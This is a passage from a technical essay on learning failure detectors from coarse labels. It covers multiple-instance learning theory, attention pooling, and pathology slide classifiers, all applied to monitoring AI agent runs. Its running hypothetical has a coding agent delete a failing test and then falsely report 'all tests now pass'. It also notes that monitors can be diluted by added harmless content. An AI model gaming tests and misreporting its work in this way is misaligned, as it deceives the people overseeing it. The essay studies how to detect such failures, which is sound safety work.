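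"Efficiently" here means that the resources needed grow no faster than some power of the problem's size, though they can still be large. If half of all 1,000-fragment trajectories fail, then $p$ is about 0.0007, and a learner that takes one fragment per trajectory would need about 144,000 trajectories to see 100 bad fragments. Blum and Kalai also give a reduction that needs less data for "rectangle" scorers, which label a fragment positive if each of its measurements lies within a certain range. Even with this reduction, the number of bags needed grows in proportion to the bag size.

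The bigger problem for agents is the independence assumption, which Sabato and Tishby consider irrelevant to many applications. Steps in a run depend on each other. Suppose agents in difficulty often repeat commands, so that harmless retries make up 3% of the fragments in failed trajectories and 1% in clean ones. Three quarters of the retries carry the label "failure", and in failed trajectories they outnumber the real failure fragments six to one. A scorer trained on copied labels will learn to flag retries. That may improve its verdicts on this data, where retries predict failure, but it will cause false alarms on any new task where successful agents also retry a lot.

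### How many labelled trajectories are enough

Sabato and Tishby drop the independence assumption and let the fragments of a bag depend on each other in any way. They compare the number of labelled bags a learner needs with the number of labelled fragments it would need for the same type of scorer. They measure this using the VC dimension, the largest number of examples for which a class of classifiers can produce every possible pattern of labels. A class with a high VC dimension can fit almost any data, including chance patterns in the training set, so the amount of data it needs grows roughly in proportion to its VC dimension.

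A short counting argument shows that learning from trajectories of 1,000 fragments takes less than 1,000 times as much data as learning from single fragments. Let $d$ be the VC dimension of the fragment scorers, and take $m$ trajectories of $n$ fragments each.

1. The trajectories contain $nm$ fragments. Two scorers that agree on all of these fragments also agree on all $m$ trajectories, because the verdict on a trajectory depends only on the verdicts on its fragments. The scorers therefore produce at most as many patterns on the trajectories as on the fragments.
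2. By a standard result, Sauer's lemma, scorers with VC dimension $d$ produce at most $(enm/d)^d$ patterns on $nm$ fragments.
3. Fitting every possible labelling of the $m$ trajectories takes $2^m$ patterns. This requires $2^m \le (enm/d)^d$, or $m \le d \log_2(enm/d)$.

Sabato and Tishby show that the VC dimension for whole trajectories is at most the larger of 16 and $2d\log_2(2en)$. This limit grows only logarithmically with the length $n$, so going from 1,000 to 100,000 fragments raises it by only 54%. The limit holds for any fixed rule that turns fragment labels into a trajectory label, as long as the learner knows the rule.

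The number of features affects the upper bound much more than the trajectory length does. For linear scorers on 4,096 activations and trajectories of 1,000 fragments, the upper bound is about 102,000. Sabato and Tishby also prove a lower bound for linear scorers, which is 13,650 in this case, so the true value is large. A developer who can describe fragments with 20 well-chosen features instead of 4,096 activations reduces the data needed far more than one who shortens the trajectories.

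The theorem is about the share of trajectories that a detector misjudges, which is a weak target when failures are rare. If one trajectory in 1,000 fails, a detector that never flags anything is wrong only 0.1% of the time. The developer has to aim for an error rate far below 0.1% or train on a set with more failures, and both require many failed trajectories.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that anyone can find a good scorer in reasonable time. For example, a rectangle is easy to learn from labelled fragments, because the learner can draw the smallest one that contains all the positive fragments. With labelled bags, the learner doesn't know which fragment of each positive bag to include, and 20 failed trajectories of 1,000 fragments each allow $10^{60}$ choices. Sabato and Tishby recount a proof by Auer and colleagues that no algorithm can learn rectangles from arbitrary bags in time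 polynomial in both the bag size and the number of features, unless the problem classes RP and NP are the same, which most computer scientists believe is false.

Sabato and Tishby offer an efficient algorithm, but it needs a subroutine that learns well from individual fragments with one-sided errors, and building that subroutine is much of the difficulty. The algorithm is also "improper", meaning that the classifier it returns need not be built from a single scorer of the original type. A developer might therefore get good verdicts on whole trajectories without getting a usable score for each fragment.

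### Scorers that no trajectory label can tell apart

Even with unlimited data and computing time, whole-trajectory labels may not reveal which fragments are bad. Sabato and Tishby give a simple example in which every bag contains one positive and one negative fragment. Every bag is then labelled positive, so the labels can't be used to tell the two kinds of fragment apart.

Suppose the coding agent ends every run in which it deletes a failing test with the sentence "all tests now pass", and never writes that sentence in a clean run. One scorer flags the deletion and another flags the sentence. The two scorers agree on every run, so we can't use trajectory labels to train a detector to flag the deletion rather than the sentence, or to check which one it flags.

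A single clean run could refute the second scorer, which would wrongly flag a run in which the agent fixes the bug honestly and then writes "all tests now pass". Under the standard assumption, the label "clean" applies to every fragment, so a clean trajectory of 1,000 fragments provides 1,000 correct fragment labels, whereas we know only that a failed one contains at least one bad fragment. The clean trajectories a developer chooses should therefore contain the harmless things that usually accompany failures, such as retries, error messages, apologies and confident summaries. Clean runs of easy tasks will contain few of these, however many runs the developer collects.

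### What attention could do with the right weights

Copied labels and average pooling treat all fragments of a trajectory alike, while attention pooling can learn to favour some of them. In *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification*, Barnfield, Cui and Lu (2025) calculated how much this helps in a model simple enough to solve. Each sequence has $L$ tokens, and each token is a vector of $d$ numbers. Negative sequences contain only standard normal noise. Positive sequences contain the same kind of noise, plus a signal $\theta\xi$ added to $R$ of the tokens, where $\xi$ is a fixed direction of length 1 and $\theta$ is the signal's strength. The positions of these $R$ tokens vary from one sequence to the next. Projecting each token onto $\xi$ would give the normal scores of the previous section, with $\mu = \theta$, but the learner isn't given $\xi$.

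The error of a classifier that averages the tokens depends on $\theta R/\sqrt{L}$, the shift in the mean given in the previous section. If the shift goes to zero as sequences grow, the classifier does no better than always guessing the more common class. Its error goes to zero only if the shift goes to infinity. With balanced classes, its lowest error is $\Phi(-\theta R / 2\sqrt{L})$. A second classifier, which weights each position separately, does no better in the limit because the signal's position varies between sequences.

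The attention classifier applies a linear classifier to a weighted average of the tokens. Token $x_k$ gets a weight proportional to $e^{\beta \langle x_k, q\rangle}$, where the query vector $q$ is learned and $\beta$ controls how sharply the weights differ. Barnfield and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of signal tokens, the error tends to zero under the best choice of weights if $\theta$ stays some fixed percentage above $\sqrt{2 \log L}$, the detection boundary for one raised fragment. Attention can match the maximum score because nearly all of the weight goes to the highest-scoring token when $q$ points along $\xi$ and $\beta$ is large.

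For $L = 10{,}000$ and $R = 1$, the threshold is about 4.3, while averaging needs a strength on the order of 100. Here are the exact error rates at this length with balanced classes and attention sharp enough to select only the highest score.

| Signal strength $\theta$ | Averaging | Sharp attention, correct direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4.3 | 49% | 26% |
| 6 | 49% | 5% |
| 100 | 31% | practically 0 |
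| 465 | 1% | practically 0 |

As before, the asymptotic threshold is too optimistic at this length, but the advantage over averaging is enormous.

It depends on the softmax, which makes tokens compete for a fixed total weight. Suppose the signal token scores 6 among 10,000 tokens. Its weight is about 2.4% at $\beta = 1$ and about 99% at $\beta = 3$, compared with 0.01% under plain averaging. Barnfield and colleagues also tried replacing the softmax with a function that sets each token's weight from its own score alone, rising smoothly from 0 for very low scores to 1 for very high ones. The required strength goes back up to the order of $\sqrt{L}$. However steep the function becomes, about half of the noise tokens score above zero and keep a substantial weight, and the noise from thousands of them drowns the signal. (The result doesn't cover a function with a learned cutoff, which could shut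 out nearly all of the noise tokens.)

### Training the attention weights

The analysis above assumes ideal parameters, which someone who already knew $\xi$ could choose, but a developer has to learn parameters from labelled sequences. For training, Barnfield and colleagues analyse a different limit, in which the sequence length stays fixed while the number of training sequences grows in proportion to the number of dimensions $d$. Their training procedure starts with every parameter at zero, so all tokens initially have equal weight.

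In the first gradient step, the query doesn't move, and the linear classifier learns from plain averages. Every token in a sequence gets the same error signal, which amounts to copying the label. The classifier's weights still pick up a trace of $\xi$. If a share $\pi$ of the sequences is positive and there are $\alpha$ training sequences per dimension, the cosine of the angle between the weights and $\xi$ is

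$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \dfrac{L}{\alpha\,\pi^2\theta^2R^2}}} .$$

The second step uses this trace to move the query. In positive sequences, a few tokens are shifted along $\xi$, so the tokens are slightly more spread out in that direction than in negative sequences. This extra spread causes the update to turn the query towards $\xi$. Barnfield and colleagues then freeze the query and train the linear classifier fully on fresh sequences. In a simulation with ten tokens, one carrying a signal of strength 5, the trained attention classifier made fewer test errors than either linear classifier.

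Ten tokens is a very short sequence. For the 1,000-fragment trajectories from the start of this section, the formula gives about 20,000 trajectories of each kind for a first step within 45 degrees of $\xi$, the same as for label copying. For 10,000-token sequences with a single signal token at strength 4.3, it gives almost nine million sequences if $d$ is 4,096. The second step improves on the first, and further steps might help more, but training that starts from equal weights begins with the full dilution that attention is supposed to avoid. The logarithmic threshold for ideal weights is therefore a poor guide to how weak a signal a trained detector can find.

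The query can also turn the wrong way and give the signal tokens less weight than the noise. Barnfield and colleagues derive a condition for this. With the usual logistic loss and small learning rates, the query turns towards $\xi$ only if

$$\pi\left[(L-1) + \theta^2 R\left(1 - \tfrac{R}{L}\right)\right] > (1-\pi)(L-1).$$

For 1,000 fragments with five at strength 4, this requires more than 48% of the training trajectories to be failures. If only one in ten is a failure, which would be normal for many agents, the ordinary spread of the fragments in the clean trajectories outweighs the small extra spread in the failed ones, and the query turns away from the signal. Balancing the training set fixes this, as does a larger learning rate for the classifier's constant term, which then absorbs the imbalance before the query moves. If the query is poorly aligned with $\xi$, attention can do worse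 than averaging, even with unlimited data for the final stage.

### Errors in the trajectory labels

The discussion so far has assumed that trajectory labels are correct, but real ones may be wrong, as when a benchmark marks a harmful run as solved. *More Supervision, Less Computation* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2016) studies a case in which a share $\alpha$ of the labels is genuine and coin flips replace the rest, so that $(1+\alpha)/2$ of all labels are correct. Each example is a vector of $d$ numbers, such as the pooled features of a trajectory. The learner has to find out whether the two classes differ at all, and if they do, they differ in the averages of only $s$ of the numbers.

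Let $\gamma$ be the squared distance between the class averages, measured in units of the noise. With $m$ examples, and leaving out constant factors, detection becomes possible when $\gamma$ exceeds the smaller of

$$\sqrt{\frac{s\log d}{m}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{s \log d}{\alpha^2 m}.$$

A learner can reach the first quantity without the labels, by checking whether the examples fall into two groups. The second is what a learner can reach with the labels, and it grows as $1/\alpha^2$. Once $\alpha$ drops below $(s \log d/m)^{1/4}$, the first is smaller and the labels no longer help. With 10,000 trajectories and 4,096 features, 20 of which differ between the classes, this happens at an $\alpha$ of about 0.36. About 3,600 labels are then genuine and 68% of all labels are correct, but detection is still about as hard as with no labels. If every label were genuine, the classes could be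 almost eight times closer together in squared distance and a learner could still detect the difference.

Labels also reduce computing time. The label-free method that reaches the first quantity must search all sets of $s$ features, which takes exponential time. Yi and colleagues show that, without labels, a broad class of fast algorithms needs a $\gamma$ of about $\sqrt{s^2/m}$. In the example, labels with an $\alpha$ between roughly 0.29 and 0.36 help the fast algorithms but not the best possible one.

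This result covers random errors in single examples, so it doesn't apply directly to copied labels, which are wrong in only one direction and shared by a whole trajectory. It also doesn't cover the systematic errors in many real labels. For example, if an evaluator marks every run with a deleted test as "passed", a larger training set will only make the detector more likely to treat deleting tests as acceptable.

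### Outcome labels in reinforcement learning

A similar problem arises in reinforcement learning, where an agent can learn from feedback on each step ("process supervision") or only from the final result ("outcome supervision"). In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, outcome supervision requires no more data than process supervision, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps $H$. Many researchers have assumed that learning from outcomes is much harder.

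In this setting, every step earns a hidden reward, and the learner sees only the sum. The learner fits a reward model so that the predicted step rewards add up to the observed totals, then gives these predictions to any algorithm that needs step rewards. Errors in the predictions can cancel, so a model that greatly overestimates the reward at step 10 and underestimates it by the same amount at step 20 still gets the total right. The proof limits these errors using the Markov property, which means that what happens after a given state doesn't depend on how the agent got there. If the agent often reaches the same state by many different paths, an error that varies between those paths will show up in the totals, because later steps can't cancel it each time.

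The resulting error in a new policy's estimated average reward is at most of the order

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{m}},$$

where $m$ is the number of trajectories, $|\mathcal{R}|$ the number of candidate reward models and $\delta$ the allowed chance that the bound fails. The coverage coefficient $C$ is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes some action in some state and how often the policy that produced the data did. Earlier analyses used the same ratio for whole trajectories, which can be vastly larger. If the data come from choosing at random between two actions at each of 30 steps, and the choices don't affect the next state, a new policy that always picks the first action has a ratio of 2 per step but about a billion for the whole trajectory.

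The theorem helps much less with detecting rare failures than its headline suggests. A sum of rewards distinguishes one bad step from five, which a pass-or-fail label under the standard assumption doesn't. The guarantee also covers a policy's average reward. If one run in 1,000 fails and each failure lowers the reward by 1, a model that ignores failures gets that average wrong by only 0.001. Nor does the theorem guarantee that each step gets the right reward. If two steps always occur together, the model can attribute the failure to either one, as with the deleted test and the confident summary.

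Coverage is also an obstacle. If a harmful action makes up one in 100,000 steps in the data but one in 100 under a new policy, $C$ is at least 1,000. The problem is worse for language models because the state normally includes all the text so far. No two paths then lead to the same state, so the ratio per step becomes the ratio for the whole trajectory. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie point this out when discussing a common method of training language models on preferences. The power of $H$ also matters, since keeping the bound constant as $H$ grows from 28 to 400 steps takes almost 3,000 times as many trajectories.

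Their second result may be more useful to a developer who can restart an agent from the middle of a run. They show that a policy's *advantage*, which is how much an action improves the expected outcome over the policy's average from the same state, can replace hidden step rewards without changing which policy is best. The developer can estimate it from outcomes alone. For the coding agent, the developer could restart 100 runs just before step 212 and another 100 just after it, and grade them all with the original tests. If 60 of the first group pass and only five of the second, the action at step 212 greatly reduced the chance of passing. Restarts can separate the effect of the deletion from that of the summary, which labels on passively collected runs cannot do. However, they take a lot of compute, since 100 restarts at each of 400 steps come to 40,000 partial runs.

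### Enough data and a hard search

The favourable bounds and the bleak training results are compatible because they apply to different learners. Sabato and Tishby's bound is for a learner that can find the best scorer in its class, however long the search takes. Such a search is realistic when the class is small. Suppose a developer writes down 1,000 candidate rules, such as "the agent deletes a test" or "the agent edits a file outside the project", and one of them is always right. A rule that misclassifies more than 5% of trajectories has less than a 1 in 25,000 chance of classifying 200 labelled ones correctly. With about 200 trajectories, the developer can therefore be 95% sure that any rule that makes no mistakes on them is wrong on at most 5% of trajectories overall, whether the trajectories have 1,000 fragments or 100,000. With a million candidate rules, about 330 trajectories would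 be enough.

A probe on 4,096 activations has too many possible settings to try one by one, so training has to improve an initial guess step by step. The initial guess usually contains no information about where the failure is. With average pooling, the training signal is spread over 1,000 fragments, 995 of which are irrelevant. With maximum pooling, the signal passes through only the highest-scoring fragment, which for an untrained scorer is a failure fragment in only about one failed trajectory in 200. Gradient descent may therefore not find the right scorer even when there are enough labelled trajectories to identify it.

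Marking some failure fragments gives the scorer a better starting point. In the example with 4,096 activations, about 250 marked fragments point it in roughly the right direction, which would otherwise take about 20,000 failed trajectories. At the speed of Zhang and colleagues' experts, marking 50 failed trajectories would take about 23 hours. Whole-trajectory labels, which are easy to collect, can then refine the scorer, because once it ranks failure fragments near the top, most of the training signal will go to those fragments.

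## Finding small tumours from slide-level diagnoses

Hospitals routinely produce coarse labels. A pathologist examines a thin slice of stained tissue under a microscope and records whether it contains cancer, usually without marking where. If the hospital scans the slide, it gets an image of up to several gigapixels with a single label. Neural networks can't easily process such a large image whole, so software cuts it into tiles. At 224 by 224 pixels per tile, one gigapixel makes about 20,000 tiles, including empty background. A diagnosis of prostate cancer may depend on spots that cover less than 1% of the tissue.

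A slide corresponds to a trajectory and a tile to a fragment. The standard assumption of multiple-instance learning fits well, because a slide is positive exactly when at least one of its tiles contains tumour. *PathBench-MIL* (2025) explains that most labels exist only for whole slides because detailed annotation needs expensive experts, and describes multiple-instance learning as the predominant approach in the field. Researchers have therefore tested attention pooling on far more data in pathology than for agents.

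### The origin of attention pooling

Ilse and colleagues developed their attention pooling with medical images in mind. Written out in full, the weights of the gated version are

$$a_i = \frac{\exp(q_i)}{\sum_j \exp(q_j)}, \qquad q_i = w^\top\big(\tanh(V h_i) \odot \sigma(U h_i)\big).$$

Here $h_i$ is the feature vector of tile $i$, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors element by element. The gated version adds only the $\sigma$ term, with its learned matrix $U$, to the plain one.

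To see how training moves the weights, suppose a linear classifier gives tile $i$ the score $s_i$, so that the slide's score is $S = \sum_i a_i s_i$. Differentiating gives

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial q_i} = a_i\,(s_i - S).$$

For a slide with cancer, training pushes $S$ up, so it moves weight towards tiles that score above $S$. For a healthy slide, it pushes $S$ down and moves weight towards tiles that score below $S$. The same function produces the weights in both cases, so it can learn to pick out tumour, strong evidence of health, or both. Because of the factor $a_i$, a tile with hardly any weight also has hardly any influence on training.

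Ilse and colleagues tested how many labels the method needs on bags of handwritten digits. A bag is positive if it contains at least one 9. The table gives the AUC on 1,000 test bags. AUC is the probability that a random positive bag scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Pooling | 10 digits, 50 training bags | 10 digits, 100 bags | 10 digits, 200 bags | 10 digits, 500 bags | 100 digits, 50 bags |
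| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum of scores | 0.553 | 0.745 | 0.979 | 0.986 | 0.543 |
| Mean of scores | 0.663 | 0.676 | 0.694 | 0.712 | 0.842 |
| Maximum of features | 0.713 | 0.914 | 0.968 | 0.986 | 0.977 |
| Mean of features | 0.695 | 0.841 | 0.953 | 0.984 | 0.959 |
| Attention | 0.768 | 0.948 | 0.970 | 0.986 | 0.996 |
| Gated attention | 0.753 | 0.916 | 0.974 | 0.987 | 0.998 |

Attention helps most when there are few labels. With 200 labelled bags, taking the maximum score works about as well, and with 500, only taking the mean score still does worse. The mean probably fails because the network limits each digit's score to between 0 and 1. If one digit in ten is a 9 and the others score 0, the average is at most 0.1, but the label is 1, so training also pushes up the scores of harmless digits.

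Bags of 100 digits are easier than bags of 10. If positive bags are an ordinary random mixture, roughly a tenth of their digits are nines, so longer bags contain more nines. A negative bag of 100 also provides 100 correctly labelled digits. Extra length doesn't help in this way when an agent run contains only one deleted test.

Attention had a smaller advantage on real tissue. On 58 breast cancer images of 672 patches each, gated attention reached an AUC of 0.799 and averaging the features reached 0.796, a difference well within the error, but attention found 73% of the malignant images (recall), compared with 65% for averaging. On 100 colon images, the AUC was 0.968 with attention and 0.940 with averaging.

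### Training on the most suspicious tile

The largest early test used the maximum. Campanella, Hanna and colleagues (2019), in *Clinical-grade computational pathology using weakly supervised deep learning on whole slide images*, collected 44,732 slides from 15,187 patients. They trained separate detectors for prostate cancer, a common skin cancer called basal cell carcinoma, and breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. Each round of training had three steps:

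1. Run the current network on every tile of every training slide to get a probability of tumour.
2. Pick the tile with the highest probability in each slide.
3. Train the network on these tiles, giving each one its slide's diagnosis as its label.

At first, the top tile of a cancerous slide will often be healthy, so the network trains on a healthy tile labelled as cancerous. The top tile of a healthy slide is the network's worst false alarm on that slide, and its label is correct, so training on it lowers the score of whatever harmless pattern caused the alarm. Over many rounds, this should push common harmless patterns down the ranking in cancerous slides too, leaving tumour at the top. The hospital's own prostate slides included about four healthy ones for every cancerous one. The network also started from weights trained on ordinary photographs, so its first ranking was not based on random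 features.

Scoring each slide by its highest tile score gave AUCs of 0.986 for prostate cancer, 0.986 for basal cell carcinoma and 0.965 for lymph nodes. Campanella and colleagues worried that one misjudged tile could change a slide's classification, so they trained a second network to read the features of the most suspicious tiles in sequence. This raised the prostate AUC to 0.991 but did not significantly change the other two. They also tried a classifier on summary statistics of the tile scores, which greatly reduced false alarms but missed too many cancers.

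The results depended on having many training slides. The team trained prostate detectors on sets of 100 to 8,000 slides and tested them on the same 2,000. The error was only starting to level off at 8,000, and the team concluded that good performance generally takes at least 10,000. Pathologists also reviewed the 12 prostate slides that were labelled cancerous but the detector had called healthy. Three contained no cancer, three were ambiguous, and the other six had very little tumour.

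To compare their approach with training on detailed labels, Campanella and colleagues also trained a lymph-node detector on CAMELYON16, a public dataset with 270 training slides on which experts had outlined the tumours. Its AUC was 0.930 on that dataset's test slides but only 0.727 on the hospital's slides. The detector trained on hospital diagnoses dropped much less, from 0.965 on the hospital's slides to 0.899 on CAMELYON16. The hospital's training set was also some 25 times larger and far more varied, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. Still, it suggests that a few hundred carefully annotated trajectories from one benchmark would be a poor substitute for thousands of varied ones labelled only by outcome.

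Even with varied training slides, the prostate detector's AUC fell by about 3 points on slides from a different scanner and by about 6 on 12,727 slides prepared at other institutions. On the slides from other institutions, it still found most cancers but raised more false alarms. This is a usual problem when a slide's score is the maximum over its tiles and the scores of benign tiles spread out.

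### When the tumour is too small to learn from

Campanella and colleagues could not control how much of each slide was tumour. For *Needles in Haystacks*, Pawlowski, Bhooshan and colleagues (2019) built a dataset that let them control the target's share of each image. Each image is a canvas of scattered handwritten digits, and the network has to detect whether one of them is a 3. The digits stay the same size while the canvas grows, so the 3's share of the area falls from 19% to 0.075%. On the largest canvas, the 3 is among 400 other digits, which is close to the coding agent's one deletion in 400 steps.

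With 11,276 training images, the best networks did reasonably well when the digit 3 filled more than about 0.3% of the image, but accuracy fell towards chance when it was smaller. On crops of real lymph-node slides, the limit was about 1%, though these training sets contained only 20 to 235 different lesions. More training images let the networks detect smaller 3s, but the number needed rose rapidly as the 3 shrank.

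Many of the networks couldn't fit even the training images, although they could memorise an equal number of images of pure random noise. Pawlowski and colleagues suspect that clutter made of real digits is harder to ignore than noise. This is a problem for detecting failures in agents, because their harmless steps look much more like harmful ones than random noise would. Taking the maximum of the features made training easiest on the digits. On the smallest lesions, averaging the features and using attention both worked better, although the team cautions that this may reflect the small dataset.

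These limits seem to conflict with the results of the prostate detector, which found some tumours covering less than 1% of the tissue. The detector likely succeeded partly because cancerous slides vary in how much tumour they contain. When a slide is full of tumour, its highest-scoring tile almost always contains some, and a network that learns from such slides can then recognise a small spot elsewhere. By contrast, every positive image in Pawlowski and colleagues' dataset has exactly one 3. Developers of agent monitors might therefore want to train on some runs that went wrong in many places, even if the failures they care about are rarer and briefer.

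### Averaging better tile features

Most pathology systems now use a fixed foundation model, a large network trained on unlabelled tissue images, instead of training the tile network on slide labels. *ReaMIL* (2026) describes encoders trained on millions of tiles, with slide labels used only to train the part that combines the tile features. The system then has much less to learn from the diagnosis, so the choice of pooling rule might matter less or differently.

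*Can We Simplify Slide-level Fine-tuning of Pathology Foundation Models?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares pooling methods on three such encoders and six tasks. Two of the methods average all tile features, which requires no training, and then apply either a linear classifier or a small neural network. The table gives balanced accuracy (the average of the per-class accuracies), averaged over the three encoders.

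| Task | Attention | Mean, linear classifier | Mean, small network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 cancer types (TCGA) | 78.8% | 81.4% | 83.4% |
| 22 cancer types (TCGA) | 84.9% | 87.3% | 87.9% |
| 12 cancer types (CPTAC) | 88.7% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| 27 brain tumour types | 65.3% | 67.1% | 68.9% |
| IDH mutation | 84.2% | 86.3% | 86.9% |
| HER2 status | 69.9% | 72.7% | 68.8% |

The mean with a linear classifier beat attention in all 18 combinations of task and encoder, by an average of 1.7 to 2.8 points depending on the task. Li and colleagues tried the maximum on only one task, with 30 cancer types and one encoder, where it scored 74.6% against 84.9% for the mean.

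So attention doesn't reliably beat averaging once the features are good. Li and colleagues trained every method with the same learning rate for 20 epochs, which may not have suited attention, but their results are consistent enough to be hard to dismiss. Developers still use attention. *nnMIL* (2025) builds on gated attention, and *Ensemble learning of pathology foundation models for precision oncology* (2025) defends attention by citing studies in which it worked well across many tasks despite being simpler than later variants. That argument favours attention over more complicated methods but doesn't compare it with averaging.

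None of the six tasks involves finding a small tumour. A cancer's type probably shows in much of the tissue, and such widespread evidence favours the mean, as it did for high-stakes conversations. If ten tiles in 20,000 contain tumour, the average feature vector moves by only 1/2,000 of the difference between tumour and healthy tissue. A better encoder can enlarge that difference, but the difference would have to be very large to remain detectable after averaging. Li and colleagues expect learned pooling to remain useful for some tasks, including those involving biomarkers and rare diseases.

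### Models that learn from what is missing

A detector can get excellent results and still violate the standard assumption. Suppose every healthy slide in a training set has a blue ink mark and no cancerous slide does. A model could learn "cancer unless there is blue ink" and get every training slide right. Under the standard assumption, only the presence of something can make a slide positive, so a model that follows this assumption could not learn the rule.

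Raff and Holt (2023), in *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*, wrote "unit tests" that catch models doing this. Their bags contain vectors of 16 numbers instead of tiles. In the first test, all bags contain random background items, and positive bags also contain one to four items that make them positive. During training, every negative bag has one extra item, with values near −10, which is much easier to spot. At test time, the extra item appears in the positive bags instead. This doesn't affect a model that looks for positive items, but a model that learned to treat the extra item as proof of a negative bag now tends to rank positive bags below negative ones, so its AUC drops below 0.5.

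The other two tests use bags that are positive only if they contain two different kinds of item. The second test again includes the misleading extra item. The third checks whether a model merely counts items. Its negative test bags contain 35 to 40 items of a single kind, up from one or two in training. The table shows the test AUCs.

| Model | First test: one kind of item | Second test: two kinds, misleading item | Third test: two kinds, changed counts |
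| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum of item scores (mi-Net) | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.496 |
| CausalMIL | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.602 |
| Feature pooling (MI-Net) | 0.000 | 0.827 | 1.000 |
| Attention pooling of Ilse and colleagues | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.477 |
| Transformer (TransMIL) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Graph network (GNN-MIL) | 0.000 | 0.678 | 0.000 |
| Hopfield network | 0.488 | 0.503 | 0.515 |

On the first test, four popular models, including attention pooling, had a perfect AUC in training but then ranked every positive test bag below every negative one. Raff and Holt also count the Hopfield network as a failure, but it had barely learned the training data, so its result is weak evidence about the assumption. The two models that passed, mi-Net and CausalMIL, are designed around the standard assumption. They were not designed for bags that need two kinds of item to be positive, so their weak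 results on the later tests are unsurprising.

The maximum of item scores passes the first test because adding an item can never lower it. The top-k mean also passes for a fixed $k$, provided the bag has at least $k$ items. Attention and the mean lack this property, so adding harmless items can lower the bag's score. Raff and Holt mention attacks on antivirus software that exploit this weakness by adding innocuous content to a malicious file. A coding agent could unintentionally have the same effect if it deleted a test and then produced pages of sensible work.

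The misleading item is extreme and perfectly correlated with the label, so the tests show what a model can learn but don't measure how often models learn such rules from real slides. Passing is also weak evidence that a method respects the assumption, because a method that ignores it and copies each bag's label to all its items passed the first test with an AUC of 0.998.

### Attention weights as tumour maps

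Pathologists want to see where a suspected tumour is, and attention weights are an easy way to make a map. Ilse and colleagues coloured each patch of a colon image by its weight and reported a substantial match with the patches that experts had marked as positive, whereas a network trained with the maximum of scores picked out only a few of them. In their example from the digit experiment, the trained attention network highlights every 9 in the bag. The abstract of *Data-efficient and weakly supervised computational pathology on whole-slide images*, which introduced the widely used attention method CLAM, also describes attention as identifying regions of high diagnostic value.

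The evidence from Ilse and colleagues consists of a few example images. They don't report how often the highest-weighted patch was positive. They also rescaled the weights in each image to run from 0 to 1, so the top patch of a healthy slide looks as suspicious as the top patch of a cancerous one.

The failed unit tests are another reason for doubt. A model that has learned "positive unless the extra item is present" can classify every training bag correctly no matter how it weights the items in positive bags. So its map of a positive bag could be meaningless, though Raff and Holt didn't examine the weights to check.

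Some recent work checks the maps more carefully. *Information-driven Fusion of Pathology Foundation Models for Enhanced Disease Characterization* (2025) measures how much of the model's attention overlaps with tumour and with benign tissue in kidney slides, which is the right kind of test. *The Next Layer* (2025) compares the maps of four attention models by correlating their weights and checking whether their top 10% of patches coincide. Such agreement is only limited evidence that the maps are right, since models trained on the same slides can share a mistake. The method in *The Next Layer* also adds training terms that discourage attention outside the tissue and encourage closer alignment with biology, apparently because its developers didn't trust the diagnosis alone to put attention in the right place.

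Ilse and colleagues propose using the weights to show a doctor which regions to examine. This is reasonable if the doctor looks at the tissue anyway, because a bad highlight then wastes only a few seconds. The weights are a weaker basis for automatic action, such as undoing the step with the highest weight in an agent's run. When a linear classifier follows the pooling, a developer can improve the map with little extra work by plotting $a_i s_i$, each fragment's contribution to the classifier's score, instead of the weight $a_i$. This separates fragments that raise the failure score from those that lower it, but checking whether the map is correct still requires individually labelled fragments.

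### From tiles to steps

Tiles have no time order, and attention pooling gives the same output if they are shuffled. *Mitigating Spatial Blindness in Multiple Instance Learning for Whole-Slide Image Analysis* (2026) still describes aggregation based on appearance alone as a strong baseline. Order matters in a trajectory, because sending a file to an outside server before reading a password is different from sending it afterwards. Earlier context matters too. A tumour cell looks malignant in its own tile, but deleting a test may be what the user asked for. A step's features therefore need to include what came before it. Language-model activations include this context automatically, which is one reason to try attention on them, as monitors of very long prompts do.

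Slide labels are also better than most labels on agent runs. When pathologists reviewed the errors of Campanella and colleagues' detectors, they found 37 wrong labels in 4,832 test slides, or 0.8%. The true rate may be higher, since nobody reviewed the slides on which detector and label agreed. Even a low rate can distort an evaluation: correcting the 23 errors in the lymph-node set raised its AUC from 0.965 to 0.989. A diagnosis records whether the slide contains a tumour, which is what the detector has to predict, while a test suite only shows whether the final code works. A slide correctly labelled healthy contains no tumour, but most successful coding runs contain at least one error. On such runs, the training method that takes the worst false alarm from each clean example would sometimes teach the network to ignore a real mistake.

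Good labels sometimes take expert work, even in pathology. Campanella and colleagues could query a database for prostate and lymph-node diagnoses, but an expert had to read the free-text reports for the skin slides. *Unleashing the potential of digital pathology data by training computer-aided diagnosis models* notes that most hospitals keep free-text reports, which a medical expert usually has to interpret. Few agent developers have 10,000 varied runs with outcomes as trustworthy as a diagnosis.

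Raff and Holt's tests need no new labels and can be applied to AI trajectories almost unchanged. A developer can add a harmless phrase to every clean training run, train the monitor, and test it on a set where only the failed runs contain the phrase. If the AUC falls below 0.5, the monitor has learned to treat the phrase as a sign that nothing went wrong.

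## Finding false statements from answer-level labels

When a language model answers questions from memory, the bag is one answer, the fragments are its tokens, and the label records whether the answer contains a factual error, often called a hallucination. The detector uses each token's hidden state, a vector of several thousand activations from one of the model's middle layers.

Many earlier detectors used the hidden state of a single token, usually the last. This works fairly well because the last hidden state can carry information about everything before it. But in "Louis Pasteur discovered penicillin in his laboratory in Paris", the error is at the start, and the hidden state at the final word may carry little information about it.

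### HaMI and the cost of asking again

Niu, Haddadi and Pang (2025), in *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection*, treat this as multiple-instance learning. Their detector, HaMI, works as follows:

1. A small network gives each token's hidden state a score between 0 and 1.
2. HaMI averages the $k$ highest scores, where $k$ is a tenth of the number of tokens, rounded down, plus one. For a 10-token answer, $k$ is 2.
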